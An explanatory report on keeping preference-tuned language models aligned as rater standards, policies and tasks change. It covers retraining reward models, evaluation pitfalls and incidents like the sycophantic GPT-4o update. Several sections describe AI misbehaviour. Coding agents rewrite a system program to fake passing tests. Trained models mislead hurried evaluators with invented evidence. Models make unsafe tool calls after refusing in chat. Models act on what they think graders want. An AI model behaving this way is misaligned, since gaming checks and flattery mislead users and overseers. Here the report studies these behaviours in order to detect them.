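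Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but they may have come to expect more. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated these explanations using 1.26 million blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only contests between fixed versions of models, meaning dated vendor releases and open models with published weights. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad.

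For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1 per cent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether something other than the voters could explain the rise:

| Rival explanation | Votes compared | Monthly rise (percentage points) |
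|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Vendors changed how they ran the models | Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different people voted | Each voter's later votes against their own earlier ones | 1.90 |

The rise remained after every check. Voters who joined later were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote, so they probably brought higher standards from elsewhere. The cause of the rise is less certain. Better models are the obvious explanation, but average model quality rose almost steadily over time, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The log contains no prompt text, and its "voters" are network addresses, which several people may share. Voters may also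 have become better at noticing flaws without demanding more.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner did not change (95 per cent interval: −1.9 to +1.9 points). That share fell during 2023, but the votes from that year were few and covered a small set of early models, so the evidence for stability is firm only for 2024.

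This is fairly good news for preference tuning, which mostly uses comparisons. A judgement that one answer is better than another probably stays valid longer than an absolute rating, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five or a label of "acceptable". A developer who pools absolute ratings from different years is combining ratings made to different standards.

Because ratings rose by similar amounts across models, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change from other models' contests and subtracted it. For 18 frequently judged models, this cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer can make a similar correction by having raters periodically judge the same saved answers. If they reject 17 per cent of the saved answers in January and 22 per cent in April, while their rejections of the policy's new answers rise from 12 to 18 per cent, changing standards could account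 for five points of that six-point rise.

Some changes in standards reverse which of two answers raters prefer, as the move away from cautious refusals probably did. To detect such reversals, a developer can show old pairs of answers to current raters and check whether they disagree with the old verdicts more often than with one another. A raw count of changed verdicts is misleading because raters disagree even when standards have not changed. If 73 per cent of raters prefer one answer, two raters chosen at random will disagree 39 per cent of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27).

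### Giving older comparisons less weight

If standards have changed, training can give more weight to recent comparisons. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes non-stationary DPO, which multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by γ^k, where k is the comparison's age in time steps and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With a monthly discount of 0.95, a two-year-old comparison has a weight of 0.95^24, or about 0.29, so between three and four of them equal one new comparison.

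Whether that is enough depends on when standards changed. Suppose a developer has collected the same number of comparisons every month for two years, and raters reversed their view of some type of answer six months ago. The last column of the table shows how many months of equally weighted comparisons would give the same random error as the weighted data. This number is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

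| Monthly discount | Weight at two years | Share of total weight from the last six months | Equivalent months of data, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 25% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 37% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 51% | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 74% | 9 |

With a discount of 0.95, the old view still has most of the weight, so the policy would learn the outdated preference. A discount of 0.8 fixes this, but if standards had not changed, the developer would have discarded the equivalent of 15 months of comparisons. Any discount also shifts training away from subjects that raters last covered long ago, even if nothing about those subjects has changed.

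Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, survey answers moved gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In others, the labels switched partway through from one reward model to another, or from a helpfulness score to a safety score. Non-stationary DPO ranked over 60 per cent of test pairs correctly on the opinion data, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. On the helpfulness and safety data, its lead reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most of the comparisons. With no drift, the two methods did equally well, so the loss of data in the table above need not reduce accuracy much when comparisons are plentiful.

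These gains are weak evidence about drift in real data. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed alike when the switch affected 70 per cent of comparisons or fewer, and a change of standards that reversed more than 70 per cent of verdicts would be extraordinary. They also measured only how well the models ranked recorded pairs, which poorly predicted the quality of new answers in earlier DPO experiments. Choices on Chatbot Arena barely changed in 2024, so discounting all comparisons by age seems too broad. An old comparison in which a correct sum beat an incorrect one is still valid, so it makes more sense to discount only the categories where current raters contradict the old verdicts.

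### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A reward model can become less accurate even if raters never change their minds, because training changes the policy's answers that the reward model scores. Statisticians call this covariate shift, when the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same.

Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. If it is fitted to answers of 50 to 150 words, the line slopes upwards, so the model still gives longer answers higher scores when the policy starts writing 400-word answers. Collecting more short answers would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the line would still slope upwards, whereas a line fitted to long answers would slope downwards.

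Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the general version of this. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, unlimited comparisons from the starting model need not produce the best reward model for the current policy. Their correction retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

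weight = [π_now(w|x) × π_now(l|x)] / [π_start(w|x) × π_start(l|x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer w and half as likely to write the rejected answer l, the pair's weight is 1.5. The method needs no new labels, but it needs the probabilities from the model that wrote the answers, which developers who use public datasets often lack.

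On long texts, the weights become extreme. If every token in two 100-token answers is 5 per cent more likely than before, the pair's weight is about 17,000, and a few such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01. This makes training stable but removes most of the correction.

In the main test, a one-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries, and a gold reward model compared them with reference summaries. Ordinary PPO won 62.9 per cent of comparisons, and the full method won 73.6 per cent. The full method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent. Adding one reweighted retraining raised it to 68.6 per cent, and adding a second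 raised it to 71.7. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the policy move further in stages.

Reweighting the old comparisons also cannot show whether people like a habit the policy has developed if that habit is absent from those comparisons.

A developer can test for this shift by having people judge pairs of the current policy's answers, then comparing the reward model's accuracy on those pairs with its accuracy on older pairs it was not trained on. New pairs may be harder to judge because both answers are good, so the developer should also measure how often raters agree with each other on each set. A fall in the reward model's accuracy without a similar fall in human agreement points to covariate shift.

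### Retraining the reward model

The direct remedy is to collect judgements on the policy's new answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a gold model instead of people to judge the answers. In the first round, gold scores collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained at the end.

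Two choices made a large difference:

- **Which comparisons to use.** Pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. With pooling, the cost of training the reward model grows each time. Over four rounds it processes ten rounds' worth of data (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) instead of four.
- **Where to restart the policy.** Returning to the supervised fine-tuned model each time was the most reliable. When the team instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, despite the newer reward models.

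Restarting discards whatever the previous policy had learned, which Wolf and colleagues think limits how far the policy can improve. They also used very small models and an extremely weak KL penalty, so over-optimisation was probably more severe than in ordinary training. The advice to pool everything also depends on the gold model's standards staying fixed, as they did in the experiment. If people's standards changed between rounds, pooling would mix contradictory labels, so developers should check old verdicts before adding them to new ones.

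Their experiment also leaves out the main expense, human judgements. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, try to avoid that expense by assuming that training has improved the policy. After each policy update, they pair an answer from the new policy with one from the old policy, label the new one as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs and some earlier data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after two policy updates with a reward-model update in between, compared with 47.2 per cent after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model. The whole process ran on eight A100 GPUs.

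The assumption that newer answers are better fails once reward hacking has begun. If an update makes answers more polished and less accurate, the new labels teach the reward model to favour polish even more. Mutual-Taught stops when the new policy wins less than 60 per cent of comparisons with the old one, and it discards pairs in which the newer answer scores much lower. But both safeguards rely on the existing reward model, so neither can catch an error that model already has. The retrained reward model did improve on RewardBench, from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent, but nearly all of the gain was in reasoning, with little change in chat or safety. In Dynalize's retraining test, a policy trained on the updated reward model still got worse after its peak, which is another reason to judge such methods by fresh human ratings.

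### From answering to acting

New tasks can change what counts as good behaviour. A chat assistant can refuse a harmful request by saying no. If an agent with access to a bank's payment system is asked to make a harmful transfer, it also has to avoid making the transfer.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals carry over from chat to actions. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for ordinary chat and others for a model that could call tools, such as a tool for changing a student's grade. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, for example those that requested protected data or left out a required approval. Between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The last two columns show how this rate depended on the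 instructions the developer gave the model beforehand.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call despite chat refusal, neutral instructions | Unsafe call despite chat refusal, safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Safety reminders helped some models a great deal but barely helped Mistral. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it called tools on only 11 per cent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an earlier study, also found that models refused in text while making forbidden tool calls.

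Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all. The activity that accompanies refusal in chat therefore explains only part of the failure.

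These results fit the idea that preference tuning on chat taught the models to refuse in words without teaching them to refrain from acting. They don't establish it, because nobody varied the training. The tool-use versions of the requests also named specific tools, and this difference in wording could account for some of the gap.

Training on agentic tasks can also make agents misbehave. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on coding tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes. The models learned to cheat, in one case by replacing a system program with a dummy that always reported success. They also cheated in some new environments, mostly ones involving code, but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. These rewards did not use human preferences, so better chat comparisons would not have closed the loopholes.

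To tell these causes apart, a developer can run the same matched requests on versions of a model saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after any training on agentic tasks. If preference tuning raises refusals in chat but leaves unsafe tool calls unchanged, its effects have not carried over to tool use. If unsafe tool calls become common only after the agentic training, the rewards used in that training are the more likely cause.

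### Long conversations

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models cope with this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

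Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the pieces arrived one at a time. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The models mostly became less reliable. Their best attempts were 16 per cent worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a later test by Laban's team, in which newer models lost 33 per cent. Some of those models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

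Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. Preference tuning may encourage this, because raters who see a single exchange could well prefer a full answer to a clarifying question, and longer answers contained more assumptions. But the team did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so this explanation remains a guess. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that performance partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's earlier answers from the conversation. This suggests that models have difficulty handling earlier text, which could happen with or without preference tuning.

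Software around the model can help a little. When each new message repeated everything the user had said so far, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored with complete instructions. Developers will probably also need comparisons of whole conversations, in which a good early question gets credit for the answer it makes possible.

All these tasks tested whether the final result was correct, so they do not show whether refusals weaken as a conversation gets longer. A developer can test that by placing the same harmful request in the first message of some conversations and after dozens of harmless messages in others.

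### A refresh procedure

The right interval between checks is unknown, but checking every three months and before each major release is a reasonable start. A developer should decide in advance how large a change will trigger action.

1. Save about 400 pairs of answers covering the main tasks, and never train on them. At each check, ask two current raters which answer is better and, as a separate question, whether each answer is acceptable. With 400 independent judgements, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about five points.
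2. Draw a similar number of recent prompts at random, then add extra ones from new tasks, long conversations and tool use. Have the current policy answer each prompt twice, and record its actions as well as its words. Ask the same raters to judge these pairs.
3. If raters accept fewer of the saved answers but still choose the same winners, keep the old comparisons. Correct any absolute ratings by the change on the saved answers, and report the uncorrected figure too, because users' needs may really have grown.
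4. If raters contradict the old verdicts more often than they contradict each other, find the categories responsible and relabel those. Where relabelling costs too much, discount the old comparisons in those categories only.
5. If the reward model has become less accurate on the new pairs but raters agree with one another as much as before, collect more comparisons of the current policy's answers. Retrain the reward model on these and on all the old comparisons that still hold. Reweighting the old data can serve as a stopgap.
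6. If the trouble is confined to one kind of task, collect judgements there. For tool use, raters should compare complete attempts, including every action, and automatic checks should block forbidden calls. First repair any loophole in an automatic reward, since new preference data will not remove it.
7. After retraining the reward model, train the policy again from the supervised fine-tuned model. Have people compare it with the old policy on prompts that neither has trained on, and release it only if it wins without losing ground on safety or accuracy.

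## Testing a tuned model when polish can fool the test

Before releasing a retrained policy, developers usually have people or a judge model compare its answers with the old policy's. If the new policy wins, its answers may be better or merely more polished. The easiest tests to run are bad at telling these apart because they tend to overrate the same features as the training reward.

### Why several tests can share one blind spot

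A reward model learns from people's quick choices between answers. If developers then test the policy with more quick choices, the raters face the same time pressure and can make the same mistakes. A judge model may share those mistakes, since it is usually preference-tuned itself. For example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users after its test results looked good overall, and later withdrew it.

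Two judges that each get 20 per cent of pairs wrong for unrelated reasons will both be wrong on only 4 per cent. But if headings mislead both judges, they could be wrong on the same 20 per cent, and the second would then catch none of the first's errors.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average. Four of the judges, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. The human sample is tiny, but the preference for markdown was also strong in the full set of pairs. The judges agreed less about length. A Llama model and two Gemini models favoured longer answers,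 Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to always use a judge from a different model family than the system under test. This helps when judges favour their own family's writing, but it won't remove a preference for markdown that several families share. The paper also warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

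A measure is independent of the reward if it does not make the same errors. It may use information that the reward model lacked, such as a known answer or a source document, or it may ignore style, like a program that runs code. Independence is relative to a particular error. For example, flattery doesn't affect the result of an arithmetic check, so the check can't detect it.

### When approval rises and accuracy does not

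Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the results. Readers had the passage and three minutes for each question, far too little time to read it all. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them.

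Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three experiments. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
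| QuALITY, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, the two easiest tests for each problem | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions sounded more relevant and its arguments contradicted themselves less. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

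As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the QuALITY training code. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, so the main thing training could improve was persuasiveness.

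Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they restored the missing information problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose, so the change of model or prompt also mattered.

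According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended limiting the information as a way to imitate human raters who cannot check everything. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention this aim and presented the training as standard practice. The results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, and better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward has access to the truth.

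The critique leaves two parts of the study largely unresolved. Nobody has repeated the human evaluations, in which people accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained. Cut-off text also affected about a third of the prompts in the programming experiment, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it. The important result for testing is that the evaluators' error rate differed between the two models. A developer who measures raters' reliability on the old model's answers cannot assume they will be as reliable on the new model's.

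### What a length-controlled win rate adjusts for

AlpacaEval, a common automatic test of chat models, has a model answer 805 instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's choices:

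P(tested model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents the tested model's general advantage, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length and levels off for large differences. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero. For example, if the model term is 0.2, the length term 0.6 and the instruction term zero, setting the length term to zero lowers the predicted win rate from 69 to 55 per cent.

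Length control makes the score harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. With length control, the range narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The score's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But Arena voters also reward length and formatting, so closer agreement with them does not show that the score measures accuracy better.

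Length still has some effect on length-controlled win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's rate varied from 23 to 29 per cent when only the requested length changed.

A larger problem is that the regression controls only for length. If a model sounds confident or flatters the user in every answer and the judge favors this, the regression attributes the effect to the model term, as it would for better reasoning. Dubois and colleagues note that developers could add other measurable features, such as lists, to the regression.

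### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and promoted its second place on Chatbot Arena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" rather than the released model. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, that version fell from second to fifth. When the organisers added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

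The organisers published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. They also said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected, and that they were updating their rules.

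People who downloaded Maverick did not get the experimental version that had finished second. Style control explained only a small part of the difference between that version's rank and the released version's 32nd place. It did not adjust for emoji or a chatty tone, so some of the experimental version's stylistic advantage may have remained. The two versions may also have differed in substance. Ranks exaggerate the difference too, because many models had nearly equal scores.

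### Choosing the best of many private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Providers could test several versions and publish only the best result. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

Picking the highest of several scores overstates a model's quality, because some of its lead is luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. They also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

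In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, and said that any provider could test privately. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

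The figure of 11 points is plausible. If 50 identical models each have a score with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average. Fresh votes correct this kind of error, but they don't remove the effect of a real difference in style. If one of 27 variants wins because voters like its emoji, it will keep winning however many people vote.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers' technical reply, treats real differences between variants as harmless because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That reasoning holds if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences. But when a developer uses votes as a stand-in for accuracy, private testing is a form of best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and it can exploit voters' errors in the same way.

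### RSI Arena

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same pretrained NVIDIA model into a chat assistant. Visitors compared these assistants and NVIDIA's own tuned version blind. Before the second round, each agent retrained its model using the votes from the first. The table shows the ratings of NVIDIA's version and the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra.

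| Round | Style control | NVIDIA's version | Astra's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 1,182 | 1,161 |
| First | Yes | 1,094 | 1,095 |
| Second | No | 1,134 | 1,041 |
| Second | Yes | 1,054 | 1,061 |

NVIDIA's version led both rounds on raw votes, but controlling for style removed its advantage each time. In the first round, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that had a winner. The adjustment may also have removed some real quality. The adjusted scores differ by less than the margin of error, so they do not show that Astra's version is better.

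The second round is a small test of what happens when developers train on votes. Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's version after style control. The largest gain went to DeepSeek's model, whose median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, but another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. Across the ten models, changes in human ratings were not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores. Judged by votes alone, MiniMax's update would have looked like a success because the model gained 68 points, but its score for helping with harmful requests also rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

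Benchmarks that use a judge model can share this limitation. In the first round, scores on WildBench, where a language model judges chat answers, correlated at 0.95 with the raw human ratings. Scores on the two competition mathematics benchmarks had no clear correlation with those ratings. A judge model whose scores match human ratings this closely is an inexpensive way to predict votes, but it adds little independent evidence.

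### Models that respond to the grader

A test can also mislead if the model behaves according to what it believes the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Their evidence comes from reinforcement learning meant to improve a model's capabilities, so it does not show that preference tuning alone causes reward-seeking.

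The team trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer or user prefers the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use the style measures how strongly the model follows the grader. If the first copy uses it in 70 per cent of programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points.

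This gap tended to grow across versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training, before any safety training. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or completing the task at any cost. Such a model could do well on an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty, then behave differently where it expects another standard.

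### A test plan

Run every test on the policy before and after tuning, with the same prompts and settings.

1. **Check correctness without judging style.** Use questions with known answers, hidden tests for code and source documents for factual claims. Include free-form answers as well as multiple choice.
2. **Compare style-matched pairs.** Have a separate model rewrite both policies' answers to a similar length, format and tone without changing their claims. Check a sample of the rewrites by hand, then have people judge both the original and the matched pairs.
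3. **Count features.** Record length, formatting, emoji, expressions of doubt, flattery and refusals. A large change shows where to look for a stylistic cause.
4. **Give experts more time.** Let them use sources and run code. Have other raters judge the same answers quickly, and compare how often each group accepts wrong answers from each policy.
5. **Keep selection separate from testing.** If several versions compete, choose one using one set of prompts and report its results on another. Test the exact version that users will receive.
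6. **Vary the apparent grader.** Include realistic tasks with no sign of a test, and check whether honesty or safety changes when the prompt implies a different reward. A model may distrust such hints, so a stable result is only weak reassurance.

The following invented results show how to interpret a rising win rate when accuracy does not improve.

| Measurement | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
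| Share of wins, original answers | 38% | 62% |
| Share of wins, style-matched answers | 49% | 51% |
| Accuracy on 1,000 questions | 70% | 69% |
| Average length in tokens | 210 | 340 |
| Wrong answers accepted after three minutes | 40% | 58% |
| Wrong answers accepted after expert review | 12% | 13% |

The new policy's lead almost disappears when style is matched, so most of it came from presentation. The one-point fall in accuracy could easily be chance. The change in quick reviews is more serious. With the old policy, 30 per cent of answers were wrong and hurried readers accepted 40 per cent of those, so about 12 per cent of all answers were mistakes that got through. With the new policy, 31 per cent were wrong and hurried readers accepted 58 per cent of those, or about 18 per cent of all answers. Hurried users would therefore accept about 50 per cent more mistakes, even though accuracy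 has barely changed.

The developer should not release this policy for factual work. Shortening its answers may not be enough, because a confident tone could be hiding the mistakes. The developer should next find which features made wrong answers convincing, then correct the reward to account for them.

Other results would justify a different decision. If the new policy still won 60 per cent of style-matched comparisons, it would probably have improved in some way that the accuracy test missed, such as giving more complete advice. If its lead came only from style but quick readers accepted no more mistakes than before, the new presentation might be a real benefit.

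## What has gone wrong in released models and how to watch for it

Some faults reach users despite testing. The best evidence about their causes comes from OpenAI, which linked two faults in ChatGPT to particular rewards. Researchers have also measured verbal habits that models from many developers share. These habits are consistent with training that over-rewards style, but most of the measurements can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of other training stages. Agents' cheating on tasks is also well documented, but it is weaker evidence about preference tuning because it mostly comes from other kinds of reward.

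### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. Several rewards scored the model's answers at once, based on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them.

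OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

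Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the existing rewards score a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead.

Before launch, the model generally did well in offline tests, including tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users.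 Those signals were not independent of the training, because the new reward used thumbs ratings and OpenAI's A/B tests use them too, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

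OpenAI then changed its release rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

The explanation is credible but incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote only that each change may have contributed. It did not describe a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward mattered. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction may catch advice people come to regret. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments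 were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, so measures of continued use could also reward flattery.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In the other case, OpenAI compared the rewards directly. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

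The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT users could choose a personality at the time, and one option, called Nerdy, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in other ChatGPT responses. Part of the difference came from the setting's instructions, which were to be playful and to treat the world as strange.

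To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, OpenAI compared the rewards of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers that did not. Comparing answers to the same task matters because a whimsical task might lead to both more mentions of goblins and higher scores. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

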